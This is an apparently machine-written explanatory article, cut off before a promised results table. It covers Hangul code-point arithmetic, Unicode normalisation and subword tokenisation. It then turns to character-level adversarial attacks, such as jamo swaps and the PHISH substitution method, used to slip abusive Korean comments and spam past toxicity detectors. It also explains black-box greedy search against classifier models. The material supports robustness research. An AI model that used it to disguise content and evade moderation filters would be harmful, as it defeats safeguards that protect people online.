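# Tokenisation and character-level adversarial attacks on Korean and other non-Latin scripts

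## How do Korean, Chinese and other scripts build characters from parts?

Many writing systems assemble each written character from smaller parts. A Korean character is a block of two or three letters, most Chinese characters combine components that recur in other characters, and a Tibetan or Hindi syllable is a consonant with vowel signs, and sometimes further consonants, around it. Changing one of these parts often leaves a text that people can still read without much trouble, but it changes the input to a language model, which works on character codes rather than shapes. Some internet users make such changes to get abusive comments past automatic filters, and researchers make them to test how far models depend on exact spelling. This section starts with Korean because modern Korean characters all follow one rule of construction.

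Changing the first vowel in 감기 (*gamgi*), "a cold", from ㅏ to ㅓ produces 검기 (*geomgi*). A Korean reader who sees 검기에 걸렸어요 instead of 감기에 걸렸어요, "I've caught a cold", notices the slip and recovers the intended word, because the verb is the usual one for falling ill. Software treats 감 and 검 as two different characters, as unrelated as A and Q.

### The Korean syllable block

The letters of Hangul, the Korean alphabet, are called *jamo*. Writers group them into square syllable blocks, each with an initial consonant, a vowel and an optional final consonant. The Unicode Consortium counts 19 initials, 21 vowels and 27 finals in modern Korean. These combine into 19 × 21 = 399 blocks without a final and 399 × 27 = 10,773 with one, or 11,172 in all.

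The vowel determines the layout of the block. An initial consonant goes to the left of a vertical vowel such as ㅏ or ㅓ and above a horizontal one such as ㅗ, and a final consonant goes underneath. Replacing ㅏ with ㅓ only moves a short stroke from the right of a line to its left, but replacing ㅏ with ㅗ rearranges the block, as when 감 becomes 곰 ("bear").

Unicode assigns each of the 11,172 blocks its own code point, the number that stands for a character in a file. The numbers follow from a formula, which the Unicode Consortium sets out with sample code:

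code point = 0xAC00 + (initial × 21 + vowel) × 28 + final

The prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal number; 0xAC00 is 44,032 in ordinary notation, and a code point with that value appears as U+AC00. Each letter enters the formula as its place in a fixed list that starts from 0. The multiplier for the finals is 28 and not 27 because "no final" takes place 0. In these lists the initial ㄱ is 0, the vowel ㅏ is 0, the vowel ㅓ is 4 and the final ㅁ is 16, so that:

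- 가 = 44,032 + (0 × 21 + 0) × 28 + 0 = 44,032, or U+AC00
- 감 = 44,032 + (0 × 21 + 0) × 28 + 16 = 44,048, or U+AC10
- 검 = 44,032 + (0 × 21 + 4) × 28 + 16 = 44,160, or U+AC80

The calculation also works in reverse. Subtracting 44,032 from the code of 검 leaves 128. Dividing 128 by 588 (21 × 28) gives 0, the initial ㄱ, with a remainder of 128. Dividing that remainder by 28 gives 4, the vowel ㅓ, with a remainder of 16, the final ㅁ. Each block therefore has exactly one decomposition into two or three jamo. Lee, Cognetta and colleagues (2025) build a translation system on this property in *Jamo-Level Subword Tokenization in Low-Resource Korean Machine Translation*. They count 68 jamo, while other authors count 51. In the count of 51, ㅁ is one letter wherever it appears. The count of 68 presumably lists initials and finals separately and adds a symbol for the empty final.

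The formula also gives the number of blocks that differ from a given block by one component. There are 18 other initials, 20 other vowels and 27 other options for the final slot, counting the empty one, so every syllable has 18 + 20 + 27 = 65 neighbours. All 65 are valid code points because the 11,172 combinations fill the range from U+AC00 to U+D7A3 without a gap, so an attacker can produce them without a dictionary. Changing the final shifts the code by at most 27, changing the vowel shifts it by a multiple of 28, and changing the initial shifts it by a multiple of 588. For example, changing the vowel in 감 to get 검 shifts the code by 4 × 28 = 112.

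The two-syllable word 감기 has 130 variants with one altered component. A ten-syllable sentence has 650, and another 190,125 in which two syllables each have one altered component.

Not all of these variants are useful for disguising a text. Stratos (2017), in *A Sub-Character Architecture for Korean Language Processing*, found 1,315 different Korean syllables in a training set of about 5,400 sentences, about 12 per cent of those in Unicode. Many variants of a common syllable are therefore rare blocks that stand out to a reader. Other changes produce a different everyday word. Replacing the second ㄱ of 감기 with ㅈ, for example, produces 감지 ("detection"), and the reader has no hint that anything is wrong. An attack can search all 65 variants, but a reader can undo only some of the changes.

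### Chinese components and attached signs

Chinese characters also have parts, but no regular system determines which combinations are valid. The character 跑, "to run", combines 足, "foot", which points to the meaning, with 包, which points to the sound. Replacing the foot component with the water component 氵 gives 泡, "bubble", and replacing it with the hand component 扌 gives 抱, "to embrace". Many other replacements produce shapes that are not characters, and nobody can type a shape that has no code point. Stratos notes that software can derive the jamo of any Korean syllable by arithmetic, but for Chinese it needs a dictionary of characters and their components, and such dictionaries are incomplete. Attacks on Chinese therefore start from lists of existing characters that look or sound alike.

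Devanagari, the script of Hindi, and the Tibetan script use a third method, in which consonants and vowel signs have separate code points. In Devanagari, the consonant क (*ka*) is U+0915 and the vowel sign ि is U+093F. Typed one after the other, they display as a single unit, कि (*ki*). Replacing the vowel sign with ी (U+0940) gives की, which has a long vowel. Tibetan adds vowel signs in the same way and also stacks consonants, with separate code points for those lower in the stack. Because the parts are already separate in the file, no formula is needed, and an edit can add, delete or replace one code point without changing the consonant's, whereas changing a vowel in Korean changes the code of the entire block.

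Whether part of a character has its own code depends on encoding decisions as well as on the script. In the Yi syllabary of south-western China, 345 of the 1,164 syllable signs consist of another sign with a small arc on top. Readers can see the two parts, but the Unicode Consortium gives each of these signs a single code point with no decomposition.

### Three ways to store the same Korean letters

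Unicode can encode Korean letters in several ways, so two texts that look alike on the screen can differ in every code point. The Unicode Consortium's FAQ page, *Korean*, lists four types of character. One, half-width jamo, exists only for exchange with old character sets. The other three matter here, and the syllable 감 can illustrate all three.

Precomposed syllables are the 11,172 blocks already described, and they make up most Korean text. In this form, 감 is the single code point U+AC10.

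Conjoining jamo are separate code points that software is supposed to draw as one block. In this form, 감 is written as U+1100 (initial ㄱ), U+1161 (ㅏ) and U+11B7 (final ㅁ). A consonant has different code points for initial and final positions, so an initial ㅁ is U+1106. Modern browsers generally display these sequences correctly, but other programs are less reliable.

Compatibility jamo come from an older South Korean standard. They do not join into syllable blocks, so 감 spelled with them appears as three separate letters, ㄱㅏㅁ (U+3131, U+314F, U+3141). ㅁ has the same code whether it begins or ends a syllable. Koreans type these letters on their own in chat, as in ㅎㅎ, a shorthand for laughter. When someone breaks up a syllable block and leaves a letter standing alone (an exposed jamo), that letter is normally a compatibility jamo.

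Normalisation converts different encodings of the same text into one, so that a program can compare them. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences represent the same character and should always look and behave alike. For example, 감 can be encoded as one code point or as three conjoining jamo. Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers characters that may look different, such as a superscript 5 and an ordinary 5. The normalisation form NFD splits characters into their canonical parts. NFC does the same, then recombines the parts where possible. NFKC also replaces compatibility characters with their ordinary equivalents before recombining.

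For the syllable 감, the rules give these results:

| Stored form of 감 | NFC | NFD | NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precomposed: U+AC10 | unchanged | U+1100, U+1161, U+11B7 | unchanged |
| Conjoining jamo: U+1100, U+1161, U+11B7 | U+AC10 | unchanged | U+AC10 |
| Compatibility jamo: U+3131, U+314F, U+3141 | unchanged | unchanged | U+AC00, U+1106 |

As the last cell shows, NFKC turns ㄱㅏㅁ into 가 followed by a stray initial ㅁ, not into 감. The Unicode Consortium's chart *Hangul Compatibility Jamo* (2025) maps ㅁ, which can begin or end a syllable, to its initial form, and an initial consonant cannot close a syllable. The same happens with every final that is a single or doubled consonant. Of the eleven modern clusters of two different consonants, the chart maps nine to finals, including ㄳ, so ㄴㅓㄳ does become 넋 ("soul"). It maps the other two, ㅄ and ㅀ, to initials, so ㄱㅏㅄ does not become 값 ("price").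 In total, NFKC restores only 9 of the 27 finals.

The Unicode Consortium notes that two conjoining jamo will not compose if any character other than a jamo comes between them. Even an invisible zero-width space prevents composition, and the standard recommends inserting one where letters should stay apart after NFKC. The consortium also warns that NFKC and its decomposed counterpart, NFKD, "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", because they erase distinctions that may carry meaning.

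None of the normalisation forms reverses the change from 감 to 검, because they repair differences in encoding and a vowel swap changes the spelling. The altered syllable is an ordinary precomposed character, so NFC and NFKC leave it as it is. NFD splits it into its jamo, including the wrong vowel.

In other scripts, NFC does not always recombine what NFD splits. NFD splits the Tibetan long-vowel sign U+0F73 into two simpler signs, and NFC leaves it split because the standard excludes it from recomposition. NFC does recombine many two-part vowel signs in Indic scripts. A program that prepares text in several scripts therefore cannot assume that "composed" means one code point per visible character.

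### What turns a changed letter into an attack

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, intended to make a model get it wrong while people still understand it in the original sense. *Expanding Scope* (Liu, Cai and Qi, 2023) defines the task formally. Given a text *x* that the victim model F (the model under attack) labels correctly, the attacker looks for a text *x′* such that F(*x′*) ≠ F(*x*) and *x′* meets a set of constraints on how much it may differ from *x*.

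Anyone building such an attack has to decide which position to change, what to put there, how much change to allow and how to search the possibilities. Liu and colleagues use a nearly equivalent division that lists the goal separately and treats the choice of position as part of the search.

To choose which word to change first, the attacker replaces each word in turn with a placeholder for an unknown word and records the probability the model still assigns to its original answer. The word's score is 1 minus that probability. Suppose a classifier sorts messages to a clinic and labels 감기에 걸렸어요 as "colds". If the probability of that label falls to 0.3 without the first word and stays at 0.8 without the second, the scores are 0.7 and 0.2, and the attacker starts with 감기에.

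The candidate replacements depend on the script. A letter-level attack on Korean might replace a syllable with one of its 65 neighbours, while a word-level attack might use synonyms. A limit then rules out candidates that change the text too much. Liu and colleagues leave the most common function words alone, forbid changing the same word twice, and reject any text whose similarity to the original is 0.9 or lower, as measured by a separate language model. The similarity rule alone sharply reduced the success of their attacks, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the limit.

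The search method determines the order in which an attack tries these changes. Even a ten-syllable sentence has 190,125 possible double changes, too many to test one by one against a service that charges per request. A greedy search starts with the most important word, keeps the replacement that most lowers the probability of the correct label, and moves on to the next word only if the model's label has not yet changed. This takes far fewer queries but can miss changes that work only in combination. It can also be done as a black-box attack, which uses only the model's outputs, provided those outputs include probabilities.

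### Noise, disguise and search

Much published work on altered text involves no search at all, and the conclusions that it supports differ accordingly.

Random noise imitates accidental errors. A program alters randomly chosen syllables or reproduces the mistakes people make when typing. This estimates how well a model handles careless typing on average, but it is weak evidence of how the model handles deliberate attacks, because random selection mostly misses the few edits that do the most harm.

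Rule-based disguises imitate the changes people deliberately make to text. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) had specialists in Korean linguistics examine disguised posts from sites such as Agoda, Google Maps and Booking.com and write down the recurring patterns as rules. One of their harmless examples turns 한국인 여러분, roughly "fellow Koreans", into 헌쿡인 열어분. Four syllables change, each by one component. The vowel changes in 헌, and the initial consonant changes in 쿡. In 열어, the ㄹ has moved from the start of the second syllable to the end of the first, and a silent ㅇ has taken its place. The phrase is still easy to recognise when read aloud.

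Lee and colleagues build their dataset by choosing rules at random and checking that the results meet certain conditions. They don't use a model to search for the disguise that works best. A detector's score on this data is evidence of how it handles tricks that native speakers really use, but the researchers chose the mix of tricks, which may not match how often each appears online. A user who tries another spelling after a post is removed is doing something closer to a search for a disguise that works.

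A search against a victim model looks for the worst-case edit. If it succeeds, it proves that a damaging edit exists within the stated limit and that this method can find it. It doesn't show how often such an edit would occur without a search, and an edit that defeats one model may not affect another. A failed search doesn't prove that no damaging edit exists, since a better search could still find one.

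Researchers report these results using a few standard measures. Accuracy is the share of texts that a model labels correctly. F1 combines precision (the share of texts flagged as toxic that are toxic) and recall (the share of toxic texts that the model flags) as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). When toxic texts are rare, F1 is more informative than accuracy, because a detector that flags nothing can still be highly accurate. Attack success rate is the share of originally correct answers that an attack turns into wrong ones. Liu and colleagues, for instance, skip texts that the model had already misjudged.

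The same experiment can therefore yield different figures. If a model labels 90 of 100 texts correctly and an attack overturns 45 of those answers, the attack success rate is 50 per cent and the remaining accuracy is 45 per cent. The perturbation rate, the share of a text that an attack alters, also needs a stated unit, because changing 감기 to 검기 alters one word out of one, one syllable out of two and one jamo out of five.

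## What happens to the tokens when one part of a character changes?

Changing 감기 to 검기 alters one jamo out of five, but a language model does not work on jamo. A separate program, the tokeniser, first cuts the text into subword tokens, often whole words or parts of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. For each number, the model has a row of values learned in training, called the token's embedding. Suppose 감 is token 5,012 and 검 is token 31,877. Those numbers do not reflect that the syllables share ㄱ and ㅁ, so the model can learn of the resemblance only from how people use the syllables.

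### From syllables to bytes

Many tokenisers spell out a character in bytes when their vocabulary has no token for it. A byte is a number from 0 to 255. UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text, uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter and three for a Korean syllable, a Devanagari letter or most Chinese characters. For a three-byte character it splits the code point into a × 4,096 + b × 64 + c, with b and c below 64, and stores the bytes 224 + a, 128 + b and 128 + c. In hexadecimal, the three syllables from the running example come out as follows:

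- 감 = 44,048 = 10 × 4,096 + 48 × 64 + 16, or EA B0 90
- 가 = 44,032 = 10 × 4,096 + 48 × 64 + 0, or EA B0 80
- 검 = 44,160 = 10 × 4,096 + 50 × 64 + 0, or EA B2 80

Dropping the final ㅁ from 감 changes one byte, and swapping the vowel changes two. These counts vary between syllables because the last UTF-8 byte repeats every 64 code points, while Hangul syllables come in groups of 28, so the boundaries coincide only once every 448 code points. Lee and colleagues give the example of 긱 (EA B8 B1) and 깋 (EA B9 8B), whose only difference is the final consonant, but whose encodings differ in two bytes. Splitting 감 into the separate jamo ㄱㅏㅁ produces nine bytes, three for each jamo: E3 84 B1, E3 85 8F, E3 85 81.

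### Three ways to cut a word

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) starts with a vocabulary of the single characters in a sample of text. It then repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token, until the vocabulary is as large as the developer wants.

In an invented sample, 감기가 ("a cold" plus the subject particle 가) occurs four times, 감기 three times and 가기 ("going") twice. The pair 감 + 기 therefore occurs seven times, 기 + 가 four times and 가 + 기 twice. If training stops after a single merge, the vocabulary is {감기, 감, 기, 가}. The developer then adds the 256 single bytes so that the tokeniser can encode any other character.

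To tokenise a new text, BPE again starts from characters and applies its merges in the order it learned them. 감기가 begins as 감, 기, 가. The only merge joins the first two, giving 감기 | 가.

WordPiece, the method in Google's BERT models, takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, then repeats this on the remainder. It also produces 감기 | 가 if the vocabulary has the special form of 가 that WordPiece uses inside a word. If nothing matches at some point, the standard version replaces the whole word with a single "unknown" token.

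*Formalizing BPE Tokenization* (Berglund, 2023) contrasts BPE with the unigram method, which gives each token a probability. The unigram method multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in each possible segmentation and keeps the segmentation with the highest product. With invented probabilities of 0.01 for 감기, 0.02 for 감, 0.05 for 기 and 0.06 for 가, the segmentation 감기 | 가 scores 0.0006 and 감 | 기 | 가 scores 0.00006.

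All three methods therefore produce 감기 | 가, the canonical tokenisation here. The non-canonical 감 | 기 | 가 spells the same text, but Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) found in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* that models tend to do worse on such alternatives.

With the invented vocabulary, changes to the first syllable have very different effects:

| Text | Change | BPE with single bytes | Tokens | WordPiece without bytes |
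|---|---|---|---|---|
| 감기가 | none | 감기, 가 | 2 | 감기, 가 |
| 가기가 | final ㅁ dropped | 가, 기, 가 | 3 | 가, 기, 가 |
| 검기가 | ㅏ becomes ㅓ | EA, B2, 80, 기, 가 | 5 | unknown |
| ㄱㅏㅁ기가 | block broken up | nine bytes, 기, 가 | 11 | unknown |

Real vocabularies have tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, so many of them will contain a common syllable like 검 and split 검기가 into three tokens rather than five. Five tokens are more typical when the edit produces a rare neighbour of 감, such as 갆. The damage from an edit therefore depends on the tokeniser as well as the letters, and an attacker who knows the vocabulary can look up which of the 65 neighbours it lacks.

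### Characters, jamo or bytes as the starting point

A developer can also do without merges and feed the model single characters, jamo or bytes, or can start the merging from any of these. The choice determines how many basic symbols the vocabulary needs and how long the text becomes before any merging:

| Unit | Basic symbols for modern Korean | Length of 감기가 | Length of 가기가 | Units that differ between 감기가 and 검기가 |
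|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 11,172 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Jamo | 51 or 68, depending on the count | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Byte | 256 | 9 | 9 | 2 |

Longer sequences take more computation, which grows with the square of the length in a standard language model's attention layers. But a large set of basic symbols leaves less room in the vocabulary for longer tokens. Lee and colleagues measured this trade-off on Korean news text. Their syllable-based tokeniser needed about 2,100 entries to cover the characters in the corpus, which left no room for merges. A jamo-based tokeniser with 500 entries produced sequences 5 per cent shorter than that tokeniser did, and one with 1,500 entries produced sequences nearly 40 per cent shorter than a syllable-based tokeniser with 2,000. The advantage disappears as vocabularies grow, and today's large models have far more than 2,000 entries.

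In *Efficient and Robust Methods for Korean Tokenization*, Moon (2025) reports a similar reduction in basic symbols, from over 11,000 syllables to about 100 parts. Jamo-based merges can also cross syllable boundaries. For example, 합니다, the polite form of "do", has the grammatical ending ㅂ니다, whose first letter is at the bottom of the first block. A jamo-based tokeniser can make that ending a token, which a syllable-based one cannot do.

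If the tokeniser represents syllables as compatibility jamo, 감기가 and ㄱㅏㅁ기가 become the same seven letters, so an attack that splits the syllable block into letters has no effect. Lee and colleagues count this ambiguity as a drawback, because Koreans also type separate letters on purpose in chat. Swapping the vowel, as in 검기가, still changes one of the seven letters.

### Rare tokens, wrong words and unknowns

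In the clean sentence, the model has an embedding for the token 감기 that it learned from thousands of sentences about colds. After the vowel swap, it has to infer the same meaning from 검 and 기, or from three bytes and 기, which rarely or never appeared together with that meaning in the training text. Some of the replacement tokens are rare in any context. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) describes undertrained tokens, which occur so rarely in the training text that training hardly ever updates their embeddings. The best-known example, from English, is SolidGoldMagikarp, a string that had its own token in GPT models and triggered erratic replies.

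Many of the syllables made by changing one letter of a common Korean syllable are rare. A large model's training data will include some of them, though mostly in typing errors, names and transcriptions of foreign words.

Dropping the ㅁ causes a different kind of harm. The result, 가기가, consists entirely of frequent tokens, and 가기 is a real word meaning "going". A filter that looks for strange characters or a jump in the number of tokens will find little. The model has to detect the change from the sentence no longer making sense, but some sentences still make sense after it.

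Korean grammar makes such accidents likely because it works by changing parts of syllables. In *SCRIPT*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) examined a three-million-word corpus for characters that differ from the word's dictionary form. In 92.75 per cent of these characters, only part of the syllable had changed. For example, adding ㄴ to the stem 하 ("do") gives 한, a form for something done, while adding ㄹ gives 할, a form for something still to be done. Replacing ㄴ with ㄹ can therefore move an event into the future while keeping the sentence grammatical.

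When a tokeniser replaces a word with an "unknown" token, the information is lost before the text reaches the model. WordPiece turns 검기가 and every other unmatched word into the same number, so the model cannot learn to tell them apart. The particle 가 is lost too, even though it was unchanged. *Efficiency Measured in English* (Pramod, 2026) reports an extreme case with multilingual BERT and Odia, a script of eastern India that is absent from the model's vocabulary. The tokeniser produces only 1.10 tokens per Odia word, fewer than for English, but 87.9 per cent of those tokens are "unknown". A low token count can therefore mean either that the vocabulary suits the language very well or that the tokeniser has replaced most of the text with "unknown" tokens.

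Korean fares better in multilingual BERT, but it also loses information in this way. Moon notes that Chinese, Japanese and Korean together make up 22 per cent of Wikipedia but only 15 per cent of the model's vocabulary. He replaces unknown pieces with existing tokens, chosen for example because their code points are close. When he deliberately removed vocabulary entries until half the tokens were unknown, a model using the substitutes still reached 86.04 per cent accuracy on NSMC, a set of Korean film reviews to be classified as positive or negative. Film reviews tend to repeat their verdict in several words, so accuracy would probably fall more on a task that depends on one name or number.

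### Fragments of characters

Spelling a character out in bytes avoids the "unknown" token and keeps all the information, but this option is not always available. *TokEval* (2026), a suite for comparing tokenisers, notes that the widely used Hugging Face Tokenizers library leaves byte fallback off by default, and that three of the English-only tokenisers trained for the paper lacked some of the 256 bytes.

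*UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) distinguishes two tokeniser designs. With byte fallback, as in Meta's Llama 2, every token is a run of whole characters, except for the single-byte tokens used for characters missing from the vocabulary. In a byte-level tokeniser, as in Llama 3, merging starts from bytes and ignores character boundaries. To build a token for 감, it might first merge EA with B0 and then add 90. The intermediate token EA B0 stays in the vocabulary, although it is only the first two bytes of 64 different syllables, starting with 가. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), a study of undertrained tokens, traces many of the undertrained partial characters to such intermediate tokens.

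Changing part of a syllable can make the tokeniser use these fragments. If a byte-level tokeniser has EA B2 in its vocabulary but not the whole of 검, it splits the syllable into EA B2 and 80, which is two tokens instead of the three that byte fallback needs. But EA B2 doesn't stand for anything until the model combines it with the next token.

In *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested how well models handle such incomplete tokens. They found between 1,222 and 2,956 of them in each of five vocabularies, and joined them into pairs that are unlikely to appear in training data. One pair spells the Devanagari letter ट followed by the Chinese character 能. The first token holds the first two bytes of ट, and the second holds the last byte of ट and all of 能.

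The researchers used only tokens from the better-trained half of each vocabulary, to rule out lack of training as an explanation. They asked each model to repeat the phrase in four ways, such as defining it or printing it from a list of user names, and counted a failure only if all four attempts failed. For comparison, they built pairs of complete tokens with about the same amount of training. They also repeated the test after forcing the tokeniser to cut the original phrases at character boundaries.

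| Model | Failures, incomplete tokens | Failures, complete tokens | Failures, same phrases cut between characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command-R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The last column has the most informative results. Four of the five models did much better with the forced segmentation, even though they had never seen it in training and had to recall more tokens. Jang and colleagues could not explain why Command-R was the exception.

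These rates don't carry over directly to a misspelt Korean word. Jang and colleagues deliberately chose pairs that mix two scripts, whereas EA B2 and 80 appear together whenever someone writes 검. Text that mixes Korean with similar-looking foreign characters is closer to their test. Repeating a phrase is also a narrow task, although they mention that it matters when a user picks a name that an automatic moderator cannot reproduce.

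Fragments also cause errors when a model has to write a character byte by byte. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports that a large model converted to single bytes sometimes began a character correctly and continued with the wrong byte, so that a multiplication sign came out as a geometric symbol. The developers could block bytes that were invalid at a given point, but not valid bytes that produced the wrong character. A model that quotes or corrects a Korean sentence could make the same kind of error and write a neighbouring syllable.

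### Why non-Latin text starts out in smaller pieces

Even without any edits, tokenisers split most non-Latin text more finely than English. The usual measure is fragmentation, the average number of tokens per word. In *EXECUTE*, Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2025) measured it on translated children's stories and averaged the results across the tokenisers of five model families. English needed 1.32 tokens per word, Korean 2.71, Hindi 2.80 and Amharic, which is spoken in Ethiopia, 7.69. Korean words in these stories averaged 3.38 syllables, so a typical token covered little more than one syllable. An Amharic character took about two tokens.

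Chinese needed only 1.25 tokens per word, but its words averaged only 1.51 characters. Gubler (2026), in *Tokka-Bench*, recommends comparing tokenisers on the same language rather than comparing results across languages, because languages differ in what counts as a word and in how many bytes a character takes.

Most of the difference comes from the vocabulary. BPE fills its vocabulary with whatever is frequent in its sample, which is usually mostly English. When a script gets few places, the tokeniser has to spell out its characters as bytes, three for each, so the token count rises quickly. Pramod compared tokenisers on sentences with the same content in eleven Indic scripts. TinyLlama, a small model with Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, used 1.34 tokens per English word and 22.60 per word in Kannada, a script of southern India. A window of 2,048 tokens therefore holds 1,528 English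 words but 91 Kannada words. MuRIL, a model for Indian languages with a vocabulary of 197,000 tokens and a fifth of TinyLlama's parameters, used 1.75 tokens per Kannada word. Kannada can evidently be tokenised efficiently if the vocabulary has room for it. Pramod used 400 machine-translated sentences per script and did not test how the extra tokens affect a model's answers.

Features of the language also have some influence. *Explaining and Mitigating* (2025) examines why some languages need more tokens than others for the same content, and attributes most of the differences to the interaction between tokeniser design and language.

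Newer vocabularies have narrowed the gap more for some languages than for others. In Gubler's comparison, GPT-2's tokeniser (2019) covered 1.7 bytes of Hindi per token, less than one letter, while the tokeniser of Google's Gemma 3 (2025) covered 9.3 bytes, or about three letters. According to Ghosh and Jyothi, the tokeniser of Alibaba's Qwen3, also from 2025, still cuts Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and six other languages almost into single characters.

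*KORMo* (2025), which presents a Korean-English model, reports that tokenisers from the Llama family compress Korean much less well than tokenisers trained on both languages, and that the bilingual ones do no worse on English. The gap is smaller with newer tokenisers. *CHERRY* (2026), another Korean project, reports 1.80 characters per token on exam questions for its own tokeniser and 1.64 for Gemma 4's.

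The effect of an edit depends on this starting point. If the invented vocabulary had contained no Korean, 감기가 and 검기가 would each have taken nine byte tokens, two of them different, and there would have been no 감기 token to lose. Long tokens reduce the computation needed to process a text, but they also make it easier to disrupt, because changing one letter can break up a token that spans a whole word. An attack that only slightly increases the token count may therefore have hit a language that the tokeniser already handled poorly, and a model may be weak in that language even without an attack.

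### Can models take their own tokens apart?

A model could make up for all this if it had learned how its characters are built. Knowing that 감 and 검 differ in one vowel, it could consider the more plausible word. Edman and colleagues tested this knowledge directly in eleven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They asked the models to split Korean syllables into jamo, assemble syllables from jamo, and decide whether a syllable contains a given jamo. For Chinese characters, they asked the same about radicals, the traditional components. Each prompt included worked examples.

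The best model at splitting Korean syllables got 66.4 per cent right, and the best at assembling them got 63.9 per cent. The Hangul formula would have given the correct answer every time. For Chinese, the best results were 16.4 per cent for splitting and 22.8 per cent for assembling. Models did much better on yes-or-no questions, scoring up to 96.6 per cent for jamo and 81.1 per cent for Chinese components, but guessing would get about half of those right if the two answers are equally common. The models seem to have learned a good deal about which parts occur in a character and less about how the parts fit together. Edman and colleagues suggest that models do better on Korean because its structure is simpler or because decomposed syllables appear more often in training text. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones may score higher.

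Fine fragmentation did not prevent high scores on the benchmark's other tasks, which ask models to insert, delete or swap characters and words. Llama 3.3 averaged 96.4 per cent in Amharic, where most characters take three byte tokens, but only 75.2 per cent in English. Edman and colleagues suspected that the model's command of English lowered its scores, because it tends to write real words even when the task calls for a nonsensical string. To test this, they replaced the Latin letters in the English tasks with Amharic characters. The average rose to 98.0 per cent, and the score for inserting a letter rose from 13.5 to 98.6 per cent.

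They also kept the Latin letters and made the tokeniser split English into single bytes, which makes every letter visible to the model but leaves the words recognisable. The insertion score reached only 20.9 per cent, and the average fell to 39.4 per cent because the model failed most of the whole-word tasks. This supports their explanation, although Llama rarely processes English in this form and sometimes produced garbled output.

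The same tendency to favour real words could help a model interpret misspelt text. A model that changes 검기에 걸렸어요 to 감기에 걸렸어요 fails an exact-copying test but recovers what the patient meant.

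## How are attacks on Korean text built, and do they fool toxicity detectors?

People who disguise Korean text rely on readers to work out the intended words and on software to miss them. In *A Technique to Detect Spam SMS with Composed of Abnormal Character Composition*, Kim and Yu describe spam for gambling and illegal loans whose senders respell key words with unusual combinations of characters, because many filters look for fixed keywords. Some people disguise abusive comments in the same way to get past toxicity detectors, models that label a comment as offensive or acceptable.

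The most detailed evidence on whether these attacks fool toxicity detectors in Korean comes from PHISH, a program that swaps letters for others with a similar sound, and KOTOX, a dataset that imitates disguises from real posts.

### Swapping letters that sound alike

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) base the attack in *PHISH in MESH* on a table of interchangeable jamo, with separate groups for initial consonants, vowels and final consonants.

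Initial consonants can substitute for each other if they share a base sound. The plain ㄱ (*g* or *k*), the tense ㄲ and the ㅋ with a puff of air are all made at the same place in the mouth. ㄷ, ㅂ and ㅈ also have two substitutes each, and ㅅ has one. The other five initials, ㄴ, ㄹ, ㅁ, ㅇ and ㅎ, have none.

Vowels belong to the same group if one adds a short glide to the other, as ㅑ (*ya*) and ㅘ (*wa*) do to ㅏ (*a*). This gives seven groups, which cover 18 of the 21 vowels.

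Kim and colleagues choose substitutes for final consonants using the standard rules of pronunciation, under which many finals sound the same at the end of a word. For example, 낫 ("sickle"), 낮 ("daytime") and 낯 ("face") all sound like *nat*. There are six groups of finals that sound alike, and only the final ㅇ (*ng*) has no substitute. The similarity is less reliable inside a sentence, because a final consonant keeps its own sound when a vowel follows. With the subject particle 이, 낮 becomes *naji* and 낯 becomes *nachi*. PHISH treats each syllable separately, so it makes the swap whether or not a vowel follows.

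The table allows far fewer changes than the Hangul formula. Of the 65 syllables that differ from 감 by one jamo, it allows only five: 깜, 캄, 걈, 괌 and 갊. It excludes even 검, because ㅏ and ㅓ belong to different groups.

PHISH applies the table in four steps, which the sentence 감기에 걸렸어요 ("I've caught a cold") can illustrate:

1. It counts the replaceable jamo in each syllable. 감 and 걸 have three, 기 and 렸 have two, and 에, 어 and 요 have one.
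2. It puts syllables with at least two replaceable jamo on one list and syllables with exactly one on another, then shuffles both lists.
3. It works through the first list, and then the second if necessary, until the share of altered syllables reaches a rate set in advance.
4. In each chosen syllable, it replaces one jamo, or two in the stronger version of the attack, with random members of the same groups.

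Changing one jamo per syllable at a rate of 30 per cent might produce 캄긔에 껄렸어요, which a Korean reader can still sound out.

The stated rate can be misleading for short texts, because PHISH stops only once it has reached the rate. At a rate of 30 per cent, for example, altering two syllables out of seven gives only 29 per cent, so PHISH alters a third syllable and ends at 43 per cent. The rate is a share of the replaceable syllables, not of all syllables. Because PHISH starts with the first list, it mostly leaves the particles 은, 는, 을 and 를 unchanged, since only their final consonant has a substitute. More of the changes therefore fall on words that carry the content.

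Readers may not recover the original word even when its replacement sounds similar. If PHISH changes 방이 작아요 ("the room is small") to 빵이 작아요, the result is an ordinary sentence meaning "the bread is small". Kim and colleagues assume that people can read the altered texts, but they did not test this. The assumption is weakest for the two-jamo version, which is the strongest attack, because it can turn 감 into 캼, a syllable that Korean readers hardly ever see.

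### What the swaps do to detectors

Kim and colleagues tested PHISH on two collections of Korean online comments. K-HATERS comes from a news platform, and KoLD comes from the same platform and YouTube. They merged the detailed labels into "offensive" and "normal" and removed texts to balance the two classes, which left 104,112 comments from K-HATERS and 40,429 from KoLD. They used a tenth of each collection as the test set.

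The detectors were three small Korean language models, KLUE-BERT, KLUE-RoBERTa and KCBERT. KCBERT's developers had trained it mainly on news articles and user comments. Kim and colleagues trained all three on only unaltered text to recognise offensive comments, and repeated the experiment ten times. The table shows average F1 scores, and each rate is a share of the replaceable syllables.

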